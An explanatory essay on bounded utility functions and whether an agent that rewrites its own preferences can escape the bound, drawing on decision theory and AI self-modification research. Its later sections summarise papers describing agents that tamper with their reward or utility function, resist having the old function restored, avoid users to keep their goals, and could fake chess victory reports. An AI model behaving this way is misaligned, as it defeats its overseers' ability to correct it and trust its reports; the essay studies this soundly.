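# Can a Utility Function Stay Bounded If the Agent Can Change Its Own Preferences?

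## Bounded utility functions and why they are proposed

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers. The function is bounded above if it never exceeds some fixed finite number, however good the outcome. Philosophers and economists have proposed bounded functions mainly to deal with gambles that offer tiny chances of enormous prizes, since without a bound such gambles can outweigh everything else an agent cares about. One objection is that a powerful enough agent could exceed its bound by changing its own preferences. Whether that objection works depends a good deal on what the numbers in a utility function mean.

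### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. The agent picks an act, the world is in some state that the agent does not control, and the two together produce an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. If she takes it she stays dry but encumbered, whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home she gets wet in the rain, and otherwise walks dry and free. Let the chance of rain be 0.6, and let the utilities be 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and 10 for free. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

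- take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leave the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

She should take it. Each act here amounts to a gamble, that is, a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

Classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists usually mean numbers that fit an agent's preferences among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if those preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, some utility function represents them. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility defines "represents" to mean that one gamble has at least as high an expected utility as another exactly when the agent likes it at least as well. Utility in this sense need not involve pleasure. A father who would rather die than let his child die assigns a higher utility to his own death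 than to his child's. From here on, "utility" has this modern sense unless marked otherwise.

The theorem does not fix the unit or zero point of the utility scale. Multiplying the walker's three utilities by 1,000 makes the comparison 5,000 against 4,000, and adding 7 to each instead makes it 12 against 11. She still takes the umbrella in both cases. In general, if every utility U becomes xU + y, with x positive, then every expected utility EU becomes x·EU + y, because the probabilities sum to one, so the order of the gambles does not change. A utility of 5,000 is therefore not large in itself, and an agent whose utilities run into the millions need not want things more, or get more out of them, than an agent whose utilities stay below 1.

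The spacing between utilities does carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second set of utilities with the same ranking, 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, under which the walker should leave the umbrella at home (an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it). In the first set, "encumbered" is halfway between worst and best, so she leaves the umbrella only if the chance of a dry day is above one half. In the second, it is a third of the way up, so any chance above one third is enough. Ratios of differences like these describe her choices, and no rescaling changes them.

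### Capped, asymptotic and unbounded utility

Let n be the number of happy years an agent will get. Any other good that could in principle be unlimited would work as well. Here are three utility functions for n.

| Happy years, n | min(n, 9) | 1 − 2^(−n) | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.875 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.998 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.999 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | just under 1 | 1,000 |

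The first, the smaller of n and 9, is a capped utility function. It rises until nine years and is flat from then on, so the agent does not care whether it gets ten years or a thousand. The second is asymptotic. Every extra year adds utility, but only half as much as the year before, and the total never reaches 1. Both are bounded. The third is unbounded because it eventually exceeds any finite number.

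Diminishing returns alone do not produce a bound. The square root of n and the logarithm of n both rise ever more slowly, but they still pass every finite number. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the contribution of each extra unit has to fall off fast enough for utility to be bounded.

Whether a utility function is bounded depends on the agent's preferences, but the height of the bound by itself reflects only the choice of units. Multiplying min(n, 9) by 1,000 raises the bound from 9 to 9,000 without removing it. The first function's bound of 9 therefore doesn't make its agent more ambitious than the second, whose function is bounded at 1, since a change of units could reverse the comparison.

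### A test by choices

If boundedness is a feature of preferences, it ought to show up in what an agent would choose. It does, and the following test makes no mention of the size of any utility number. Fix a baseline outcome a and a better outcome b. Then:

If outcome b is better than outcome a, then utility is unbounded above exactly when, for every probability p above zero, some prize is good enough that the agent prefers a chance p of getting it, and otherwise getting a, to getting b for certain.

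To prove this, we can rescale u so that a has utility 0 and b has utility 1. A chance p of a prize c then has expected utility p·u(c), which beats b exactly when u(c) is greater than 1/p. As p shrinks towards zero, 1/p grows without limit, so a suitable prize exists for every p exactly when u is unbounded above.

Take a to be no happy years and b to be one, and try the three functions. With utility n, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 years beats the certain year, and for smaller chances there are longer lives. With min(n, 9), no prize is worth more than nine times the certain year, so a chance of one ninth or less never beats it. With 1 − 2^(−n) the agent is more cautious still. One year already has utility 0.5, halfway to the ceiling, and the agent would turn down an even chance of any number of years whatever to keep it. (A slower function of the same kind, such as 1 − 2^(−n/1000),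 would be far less cautious about small numbers of years.) In general, if M is the lowest ceiling that fits the function, the cut-off is

(u(b) − u(a)) / (M − u(a)),

and at or below that probability no prize is good enough. The cut-off is a ratio of differences, so it survives every rescaling.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if any certain payoff, no matter how good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger finite one. They use essentially the short proof above to show that an expected utility maximiser is reckless exactly when its utility function has no upper bound. They call the opposite "timid". Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses a nearly identical condition called Fanaticism, which must hold on whichever scale one measures value. He also notes how a bounded agent can avoid it. Even if the value of outcomes has no limit, their utility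 may level off as value grows, and then the expected utility of every gamble is bounded too.

### The St Petersburg gamble

The oldest reason for wanting a ceiling is a game of chance that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713. In the form now standard, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads and pays the player 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out the sum:

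1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total grows without limit, so an agent who maximises expected money should pay any finite price for a single game, even though she will get back only $2 half the time and no more than $4 three times in four. An older edition of the entry quotes Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

Gabriel Cramer replied in 1728 that people of good sense value money by the use they can make of it, and that twenty million coins are of no more use to them than ten million. This is a capped utility function, probably the first on record. Cramer knew that the cap would be controversial and offered an alternative in which utility is the square root of money. More money is always better under this function, and his version of the game, in which the prizes start at one coin, is worth about 2.9 coins.

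Diminishing returns alone keep the expected utility finite only if the prizes stay the same. Karl Menger observed in 1934 that raising the prizes enough can offset the diminishing returns. For an agent with square-root utility, prizes of 4^n dollars instead of 2^n again have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Modern discussions state the prizes directly as 2^n units of utility instead of in dollars, which makes the expected utility infinite for any agent whose utility function allows such prizes.

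A bounded utility function rules out infinite expected utilities. If a game gives 2^k happy years when the first heads comes on toss k, an agent with utility min(n, 9) for n years values the prizes at 2, 4, 8, 9, 9 and so on. The first three prizes each contribute 1 to the expected utility and the rest together contribute 9/8, for a total of 4.125, so this agent would rather have five years for certain than play. With the utility function 1 − 2^(−n), the total is about 0.859, slightly less than the utility of three certain years. If utility never exceeds M, expected utility cannot exceed M either, whatever the prizes are.

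Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson noticed that if the agent gives any chance above zero to the offer being genuine, that chance times an infinite expectation is still infinite, and every act that might lead to playing the game has the same problem. Richard Jeffrey's reply that no bank could honour the bet therefore works only if the agent gives the offer no chance of being genuine. For an agent whose utility has a ceiling, a one-in-a-billion chance that the offer is genuine adds at most a billionth of the distance to the ceiling.

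Beckstead and Thomas stress a more serious problem than the high price. When the prizes are in utility, the game is better than each of its possible results, because its expected utility is infinite and every result is finite. Suppose there are two independent copies of the game, A and B, and an agent plays B. However B turns out, she would swap her winnings for a ticket to A, yet beforehand she had no reason to think A better than B. A bounded function prevents this because it keeps the game's expected utility finite, and a finite average cannot be higher than every value that goes into it.

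### Pascal's mugging

The St Petersburg game needs infinitely many possible prizes, but a second family of cases needs only one. *Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger first promises to return tomorrow with many times its contents, and Pascal answers that the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of utility. Each happy day adds 1 util to Pascal's utility, without limit, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 utils, less the 1 util for the wallet.

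Suppose instead that extra happy days could never add more than a million utils to Pascal's life. The best possible promise would then have an expected worth of one ten-billionth of a util, and he would keep his wallet. A ceiling of 10^17 utils would be too high to stop him from paying, because the best promise would have an expected worth of 10 utils. But under any ceiling, there is some probability low enough that no promise could persuade him. With the 10^17 ceiling, a chance of one in 10^18 would be low enough, whereas the mugger could still persuade the original Pascal at those odds by promising more.

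Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in the post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). His version explains why a careful reasoner's probabilities may not fall as fast as the stakes rise. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky considers a reasoner who makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the shortest computer program that generates it. Since 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write down, including it in a hypothesis lowers the probability only slightly but raises the stakes enormously.

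This version is a threat, and an upper bound does not protect the agent from it. If n can be arbitrarily negative, so can min(n, 9). To resist such threats, the agent also needs a lower bound on utility. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound harder to believe in, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. The dispute over preference change mostly concerns the upper bound.

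Kenneth Arrow concluded from the St Petersburg game that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded, and Wilkinson reports that many economists agree. Wilkinson would rather accept long-shot gambles than a bound, as would Derek Parfit and Hájek. Theorems support both positions, depending on which gambles and axioms one allows.

### Unbounded and infinite utility

A utility function can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite utility. If a life of n happy years has utility n, a life of 10^50,000 happy years has utility 10^50,000. Every finite life then has finite utility, but there is no largest utility. An outcome has infinite utility only if it is worth more than every finite number, as eternity in heaven is supposed to be in Pascal's original wager. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal tries to escape the mugger's argument by pleading confusion about infinities, and the mugger assures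 him that his powers are "strictly finite".

If the chance of a prize is halved, an agent with unbounded but finite utilities wants a prize worth twice as much. For an agent with an infinite prize in view, any chance above zero beats every finite certainty, and a chance of one in a trillion has the same infinite expectation as a chance of one half. Continuity, one of the standard axioms, excludes this second agent. It requires that if C is better than B and B is better than A, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is $1, B is $2 and C is a prize of infinite utility, no such mixture exists, because any chance of C makes the mixture better than B. This example rules out only infinite prizes, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too quick to conclude from it that utility must be bounded. Utility n is unbounded and satisfies continuity as long as each gamble has finitely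 many outcomes. Deriving a bound from the axioms requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes, like the St Petersburg game.

All of this assumes the utility function stays fixed from the choice until the prize arrives. But people sometimes try to change what they want, and a powerful enough agent might do so at will. Does the utility function stay bounded if the agent can rewrite its preferences?

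## The argument that changing preferences removes the bound

An agent with the utility function min(n, 9), where n is its number of happy years, gains nothing from a tenth year once it has nine. But if it can change its own preferences, it could make itself want a tenth year, or a thousand, and then get them. Its utility would apparently rise above 9, and it could pass any later bound in the same way.

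### The argument in steps

An agent's satisfaction is how far, and how strongly, its preferences are fulfilled. Its capacity is the greatest satisfaction it can have with the preferences it has. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent's utility is its satisfaction.
2. With its present preferences, an agent can be satisfied only up to some finite capacity.
3. A powerful enough agent can give itself preferences with a greater capacity, and fulfil them.
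4. It can repeat this without limit, so that for any finite amount of satisfaction, some series of changes takes the agent past it.
5. Therefore the agent's utility has no ceiling.

Premise 4 has to be this strong because an agent's capacity could always rise a little further and still stay below some limit, as the values of 1 − 2^(−n) stay below 1. The words "and fulfil them" in premise 3 are also needed, because an agent that doubles its capacity but can only half fulfil its new preferences is no better off than one that fulfilled its old preferences completely.

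Physics may well stop the process at some point, which would limit how much satisfaction the agent can actually reach. But a utility function also covers outcomes the agent thinks very unlikely, including those in which it is wrong about physics, so a defender of the argument can read premise 4 as a claim about possible outcomes.

The conclusion follows if "utility" means satisfaction throughout the argument. But in the modern sense of "utility", an agent's satisfaction could in principle grow without limit while its utility stayed bounded.

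### Forum versions of the argument

The argument seems to have no standard published statement. Parts of it appear in comments on the forum LessWrong, usually in disputes about something else.

One such dispute took place in the comments on the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), a conversation about artificial general intelligence. A commenter described an AI that values only paperclips and is considering whether to value stored energy instead. If it stays as it is, it expects to end up with 10^32 paperclips. If it changes, it expects 10^30 paperclips and 10^30 megajoules of energy. Since it values only paperclips, it should stay as it is. Another commenter replied that the change scores badly only on the AI's present function, F0, and would probably score well on the new one, F1. This commenter argued that an agent that completely understood its own workings could compare many utility functions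 and pick the one that gave it the most "utilons" (units of utility) within physical limits.

This reply gives the agent a motive for changing its preferences, but the comparison requires a scale that F0 and F1 share. Utility in the modern sense has no such scale, because each function's unit is arbitrary. The commenter may have meant something closer to happiness, and went on to ask whether a researcher could tell if an agent that cares mainly about paperclips was happier than one that cares about things like jellyfish and black holes. The opponent answered that even if the researcher could tell, the agents would not necessarily care about happiness. The opponent added that an agent might just as well notice that its goals are hard to reach and switch to caring about nothing.

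A commenter on Blair's *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), an essay in favour of bounded utility, treated the bound as a condition to escape from. The commenter wrote that an agent successful enough to approach its highest possible utility would have to care less and less about every new thing, until it reached "utility death", a state of being jaded beyond all caring. If death is a solvable problem, the commenter argued, utility death should be solvable as well. The commenter did not explain how, but the obvious way is for the agent to change what it is able to care about. With that addition, the comment comes close to the full argument.

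However, an agent whose utility is near the bound need not be bored with what it has. With the function 1 − 2^(−n), an agent sure of ten happy years would gain less than 0.0005 from an eleventh, but losing all ten would lower its utility by 0.999. It would go to great lengths to keep those ten years; only additional years add little. If the agent did grow bored, its boredom would be part of the outcome and could put its utility well below the bound. Curing the boredom would then be a real improvement, and it wouldn't take the agent's utility past the bound.

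The same commenter had also asked Blair how high the bound should be. If it is low enough to matter in practice, it looks like insensitivity to large numbers, and if it is astronomically high, the agent will behave as though it had none. Blair placed it far above any hopes for humanity's future, though not wildly higher.

A third version starts from the number of people. Blair had argued earlier that each extra person adds less value as the population grows. A reader called mhampton objected that this limits only the sum over people. A mugger who offers to create a vast number of happy copies of Alice in return for five dollars will fail, but one who offers to create a single copy and give her a vast amount of utility may succeed. In symbols, suppose N people each have utility w and the total value is

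(1 − 2^(−N)) × w.

The total never reaches w, however large N becomes, but it can grow without limit if w can. Preference change is not part of the objection, but altering Alice's mind is one way w might grow.

Blair answered that giving Alice so many utils does not seem well defined. When Blair tries to imagine better and better worlds, the improvements seem to approach an optimum, whether they consist of more happy people or of one person's greater happiness. In the discussion that followed, a reader shared the feeling that one person's good must have a limit, reached for example when all her preferences are satisfied. The reader also wondered whether this feeling came only from the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after things improve. The doubt is fair, because someone who looks inward and finds diminishing returns may be noticing the capacity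 of her own mind rather than a limit on what she would prefer.

The closest published discussion supports only part of the argument. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes AIs that rewrite their utility functions to make their promises believable or to discourage blackmail. In one case, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything an agent values unless it adopts a different function. The paper concludes that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. Powerful agents may therefore have good reasons to change their preferences. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats such changes formally. But the agents in these bargaining cases change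 their preferences to influence what others do, not to gain more satisfaction.

### A model with adjustable capacity

A small model separates satisfaction from utility. Let c be the agent's capacity and let s, a number between 0 and 1, be the degree to which its preferences are fulfilled. Its satisfaction is

W = c × s.

If c is fixed at 1, W cannot exceed 1, and anyone watching the agent would conclude that its satisfaction is bounded. If the agent can choose c, its satisfaction can reach any finite number. With c = 1,000, for example, its satisfaction is 500 even when its preferences are only half fulfilled. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are therefore all true in the model, and if W is the agent's utility, the conclusion is true as well.

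But W is a feature of outcomes, like the number of happy years, and the model does not yet include any preferences among gambles. Many utility functions are compatible with always wanting more W. One of them is W itself. Another is

U = W / (1 + W).

Here are some values of U for an agent whose preferences are completely fulfilled, so that W = c:

| Capacity c | Utility U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
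| 4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.889 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

An agent with this function would raise its capacity from 1 to 1,000, and then to a million, if the changes were free and safe. No outcome is best for it, so it always has a reason to change itself further. Yet its utility never reaches 1. If it starts with a capacity of 1 and keeps doubling it, its utility rises by about 0.167, then 0.133, then 0.089, and so on, and these gains always total less than 0.5.

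The difference appears when the change is risky. Suppose the agent has a capacity of 1 and its preferences are completely fulfilled, so that U = 0.5. An operation would, with probability p, raise its capacity to 1,000 and fulfil its new preferences completely. Otherwise it would leave the agent with no satisfaction. The operation has an expected utility of about 0.999p, so the agent should accept only if p exceeds about 0.5005. A larger capacity would barely lower this threshold. If p were one half or less, the agent would refuse even if success gave it a capacity of 10^100.

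An agent whose utility is W would accept the same operation at any chance better than one in a thousand, and at longer odds if the capacity offered were large enough. Both agents can alter themselves in the same ways, and either can obtain as much satisfaction as it likes, but only W is unbounded.

### A dilemma for the argument

Someone who says an agent's utility is bounded because the agent can get only so much out of life could mean two things.

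The bound could be a limit set by the agent's present psychology. Let n be the number of happy years an agent gets and k the number it is able to enjoy. If k is currently 9, min(n, 9) describes how the agent values years now. But suppose it would also value being able to enjoy more years, and ranks all gambles by the expected value of min(n, k). It would then give up one certain year for a one-in-a-million chance of both getting 1,000,001 years and becoming able to enjoy them all. It would make the same trade for any smaller chance if n and k were large enough. By the choice test for boundedness, its utility was therefore unbounded before it changed anything. The function min(n, 9) described only the outcomes in which k stays at 9.

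The bound could also apply to the agent's preferences over all outcomes, including those in which its preferences change. A change of preferences is then part of an outcome, and the function already assigns that outcome a utility no higher than the bound. An agent that ranks outcomes by min(n, 9), whatever its later capacity, has no reason to want a mind that can enjoy a thousand years. An agent that ranks them by W/(1 + W) does want the larger capacity, but its utility stays within the same bound however much that capacity grows.

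So the change of preferences does not remove a bound in either case. In a reply to the forum question *Is it rational to modify one's utility function*, a commenter comes close to this point, arguing that if you want to change your utility function, then it does not describe what you want and so was not really yours. This does not always hold, since the agent facing the villain with the brain scanner can want to change because of what it values now. But the commenter is right about an agent that wants new preferences for the extra satisfaction when its supposed utility function gives that satisfaction no weight, because the function then leaves out something the agent cares about.

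The same commenter considers adding a "meta-utility-function" for what the agent wants to want. This can represent a wish to change preferences, but if the higher function determines the agent's choices, then the boundedness question is whether that function has a ceiling over all outcomes.

Someone could escape the dilemma by denying that the agent has preferences over all these outcomes. Many people probably have no settled preferences about futures in which their minds work quite differently. Standard expected utility theory assumes that an agent can compare any two gambles, and without that assumption there may be no single utility function covering such futures. In that case the argument does not show that the agent's utility is unbounded, though nobody has shown that it is bounded.

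The dilemma challenges premises 1 and 2 but not premises 3 and 4. Whether minds can acquire ever greater capacities is a question about minds and technology, and the answer may be yes. Premise 2 could refer to a limit on what the agent can get as it is, or to a limit on how much it values any possible outcome. Changing the agent removes only the first kind of limit, and an agent could have that limit without having a bounded utility function. Premise 1 equates utility with satisfaction. For utility in the modern sense, this assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected satisfaction, whichever preferences the satisfaction comes from, and that each further unit counts as much as the last. If satisfaction has no limit, such an agent has an unbounded utility function from the start.

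## Which utility function judges a change of preferences

Suppose an agent has preferences over all outcomes, including futures in which its mind works quite differently, and that a utility function U, which never exceeds 1, represents them. The agent could score a change to its preferences in two ways. Under current-function evaluation, it uses U, the function it has before the change, so the score can never exceed 1. Under future-function evaluation, it uses the function it would have afterwards, and the score can sometimes exceed 1, but only under conditions that make the score hard to interpret.

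### A proof that the ceiling holds

Let d be an act that changes the agent's preferences, such as taking a drug or rewriting its own code. The agent may not know what will follow, so d is a gamble. Call its possible outcomes o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, and their probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Each outcome is a complete description of what happens, including what the agent comes to prefer and what it does as a result. The expected utility of d is then

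EU(d) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + p₃U(o₃) + … ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = 1.

The inequality holds because U is at most 1 at every outcome, and the last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. If the ceiling is M instead of 1, the same steps give EU(d) ≤ M.

The agent's new function, U′, does not appear in this calculation, but it influences what the agent's successor (the agent that acts after the change) will do, and therefore how probable each outcome is. A successor that likes long shots is more likely to end up very rich and much more likely to end up ruined. But adopting U′ does not change the utility that U assigns to riches or ruin. A future with a utility of a million under U′ still has a utility of at most 1 under U.

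The proof also covers a series of changes, even an endless one. The agent that takes the first step evaluates the whole series as part of a single outcome, and the utility of that outcome under U is at most 1.

The proof assumes that U assigns a utility to every outcome that might follow the change, that the agent chooses by expected U when it decides about the change, and that its probabilities sum to one. A function fitted only to the agent's present psychology does not meet the first assumption. The proof does not require U′ to be bounded, the agent's beliefs to be accurate, or the agent to dislike change. It also applies to the earlier agent with utility W/(1 + W), which welcomes greater capacity.

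An agent whose utility function U has a ceiling of 1 can still adopt an unbounded one, such as U′(n) = n. The ceiling only limits the expected utility the agent can assign to the change beforehand, when it still judges by U. Its successor will accept gambles with a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. The agent might make this change because of a tie, an error or a strategic reason, but never because the change has an expected U above 1.

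### Ten units and a long shot

An agent with n units of some good has utility U(n) = 1 − 2^(−n). It has 10 units and can replace U with U′(n) = n. It knows that its successor could then trade the 10 units for a 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 units.

| Option | Expected U | Expected U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 10 units | 0.999 | 10 |
| Swap them for the gamble | 0.001 | 20 |

The successor would accept the swap, since 20 is more than 10. The agent can foresee this and refuses to adopt U′, because by its present function the change would mean trading 0.999 for 0.001. A larger prize would not change its decision, because no prize has a utility above 1, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of one is worth at most 0.001.

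The agent would refuse to adopt U′ even if the offer were only a possibility. If it expects the offer with probability q, adopting U′ has an expected utility of about 0.999 − 0.998q, which is worse than keeping U for any q above zero. Repeated offers would make adopting U′ even worse. A successor that won the 20,000 units would swap them for a 1-in-1,000 chance of 40 million, and the chance that it had anything left after both swaps would be one in a million. Each swap doubles the expected value of U′ and divides the expected value of U by about a thousand.

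Under future-function evaluation, the agent compares the utility of 0.999 it would get by keeping U with the 20 it would get by adopting U′, so it adopts U′. But the two functions have no common scale. If we write U′ as n/100,000, which represents the same preferences, adopting it yields only 0.0002, and the agent keeps U. Future-function evaluation therefore gives no definite answer until we specify how to compare the units of different functions.

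### Why a machine might keep its goals

Several designs and arguments from research on self-modifying machines use current-function evaluation. An early example is *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Before rewriting its code, the program must prove that, by its current utility function, switching to the new code is better than keeping the old code and looking for other improvements. It may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

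The proof must cover everything that follows, including further rewrites by later versions of the machine. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one. The machine therefore cannot approve the first in a series of changes without considering where the series leads. If its utility function were 1 − 2^(−n) and it faced the choice in the ten-unit example, it could prove that adopting U′ was an improvement only if its axioms were faulty. This way of judging changes doesn't require a bounded utility function. The machine's utility is typically an expected sum of rewards, and Schmidhuber puts no limit on their size.

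Schmidhuber builds the old function's veto into the design, whereas Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced system would come to protect its utility function from modification. Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk* that an agent does best by its own goals if its later versions keep pursuing them. He imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. The agent would then work against its original goal, not just neglect it. A system that can predict such effects has reason to avoid them.

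Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. An agent might change its utility function because storing it takes resources, because a new one would deter enemies, or because the function refers to itself. As an example of the last case, suppose an agent's utility is the total future time during which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. The agent can best maximise this by overwriting the stored function with zero. Omohundro calls this goal odd, but it is a useful test for the ceiling proof because the agent changes its function for the reason that the original function favours the change. If we cap the original at nine hours, so that utility is the smaller of 9 and the number of hours at zero, the change is still worth at most 9.

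His example of a chess robot distinguishes changing a goal from tampering with the record of success. The robot counts the games it has won in an internal register. If its utility increases with the number in the register, it can stop playing and simply raise the number. Doing so achieves nothing if its utility depends on games actually won. The robot that raises the number still has the same utility function, although it may seem to have escaped its goal by tinkering with itself. If that function equals the number in the register, it was already unbounded before the robot changed the number.

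An agent that prefers its current utility function won't necessarily preserve it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that Omohundro's argument also depends on the agent taking future changes to its function into account when it plans. Agents that do so may try to prevent those changes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps its initial reward function by avoiding both the user and the place where the function's parameters are stored, and continues to gather rocks.

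Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns the argument into a proof. At each step his agent picks an action together with a policy, which is a rule for choosing all its later actions and policies. The value of a policy is

v(policy, history) = u(history) + γ × v(next policy, history plus next action),

where u is the agent's utility function, with values between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. If the agent does not know what it will observe after an action, it averages over the possible observations. It then picks the action and policy with the highest value.

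Hibbard argues that this agent never abandons its original policy. It would do so only if some other policy had a strictly higher value, which would require the other policy to do strictly better after at least one possible observation. But the original policy already picks the best action and the best next policy from options that include the other policy's choices, so the other policy cannot do better. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not choose to modify its utility function.

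The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. It also assumes current-function evaluation, because it uses the same u to value every policy, including policies that would suit an agent with different goals. The proposition shows what follows from judging changes by u, but gives no independent reason for judging them that way.

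### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare agents that value their futures differently. At each time step in their model, an agent picks an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step, then receives an observation from its environment. They deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

Every utility function the agent can adopt assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations. The utility of a whole life is the discounted sum of these numbers, so it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a life's utility is at most 10. The functions depend only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, so the agent cannot care about its own modifications for their own sake. The proof of the upper bound above does not require this restriction.

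The paper defines three value functions, which are rules for scoring plans:

- **Hedonistic:** the agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have adopted by then.
- **Ignorant:** the agent scores the future by its current utility function, and predicts that it will act as it now plans to, whatever it does to itself.
- **Realistic:** the agent scores the future by its current utility function, and predicts how it would really act after a modification.

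A theorem about each kind shows how the choice affects the agent's behavior. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Every later step then scores 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest score any plan can reach. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always equals 1. After that it has no reason to play well, and its only remaining goal may be to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

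An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how the agent modifies itself. It expects to carry on as planned in either case, so it might adopt a harmful goal or damage its own circuits without seeing any reason not to.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still make harmless modifications, such as ones that speed up its computations. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, because a version that valued every position equally would win fewer games. The theorem does not rule out that the program might tamper with the chess interface to produce false reports of victory. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is almost a tautology that realistic agents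 do well by their original function. Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but they show that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties.

Each of the three rules gives a different answer in the ten-unit example. The scores here omit discounting and count only the final number of units. U′ exceeds the range the paper allows, so the hedonistic row goes beyond the paper's model.

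| Rule | Score for keeping U | Score for adopting U′ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.999 | 20 | Adopts U′ |
| Ignorant | 0.999 | 0.999 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.999 | 0.001 | Keeps U |

The ignorant agent gives both options the same score because it expects to turn the gamble down even after adopting U′. In fact, if it adopts U′, it will take the gamble and probably lose everything.

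### Functions with and without a shared ceiling

Every utility function the agent can adopt ranges from 0 to 1, so even the hedonistic agent never exceeds its original ceiling. With γ = 0.9, a perfect life scores 10 by the original utility function, and a life with the function fixed at 1 also scores 10. By changing its function, the agent can guarantee that it reaches the ceiling, but it cannot raise it. The paper therefore shows that future-function evaluation can give an agent a strong motive to change its goals, but it does not support the idea that utility becomes unbounded as a result.

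Everitt and colleagues do not consider functions without a shared ceiling, and the following extension of their model is not in the paper. Suppose the agent can adopt any of the functions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, where uₖ assigns the number k to everything that could happen. It makes one choice and keeps the function for good. With γ = 0.9, the hedonistic score for adopting uₖ is

k + 0.9k + 0.81k + … = k/(1 − 0.9) = 10k.

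The agent could score 10 with u₁, 10,000 with u₁,₀₀₀, and so on. Whichever function it picks, it could score higher with the next one, so no choice is best, and an agent that must always take the best option cannot choose. The same happens with any set of functions if, for every finite number, the agent can score above it with some function in the set. Ever higher upper bounds on the functions cause this problem only if the agent can also get near those bounds.

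If the agent may change its utility function at every step, its total discounted score can be infinite. Suppose it adopts a function that assigns 1 to everything, then one that assigns 2, then 4, doubling each time. The discounted scores are 1, 1.8, 3.24 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Many other plans also have infinite sums, including some that start by throwing away most of what the agent has, so the agent cannot use their totals to choose between them.

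A bounded agent can also lack a best option. Suppose the available functions assign 1 − 2^(−k) to everything, for each whole number k. Again the next function always scores higher, but no total reaches 10. If the agent stops at k = 10, its total is within 0.01 of anything it could have had. With the functions uₖ, the agent always gives up more than it has by stopping. If it stops at a score of 10,000, it could have had 20,000 or 20 million.

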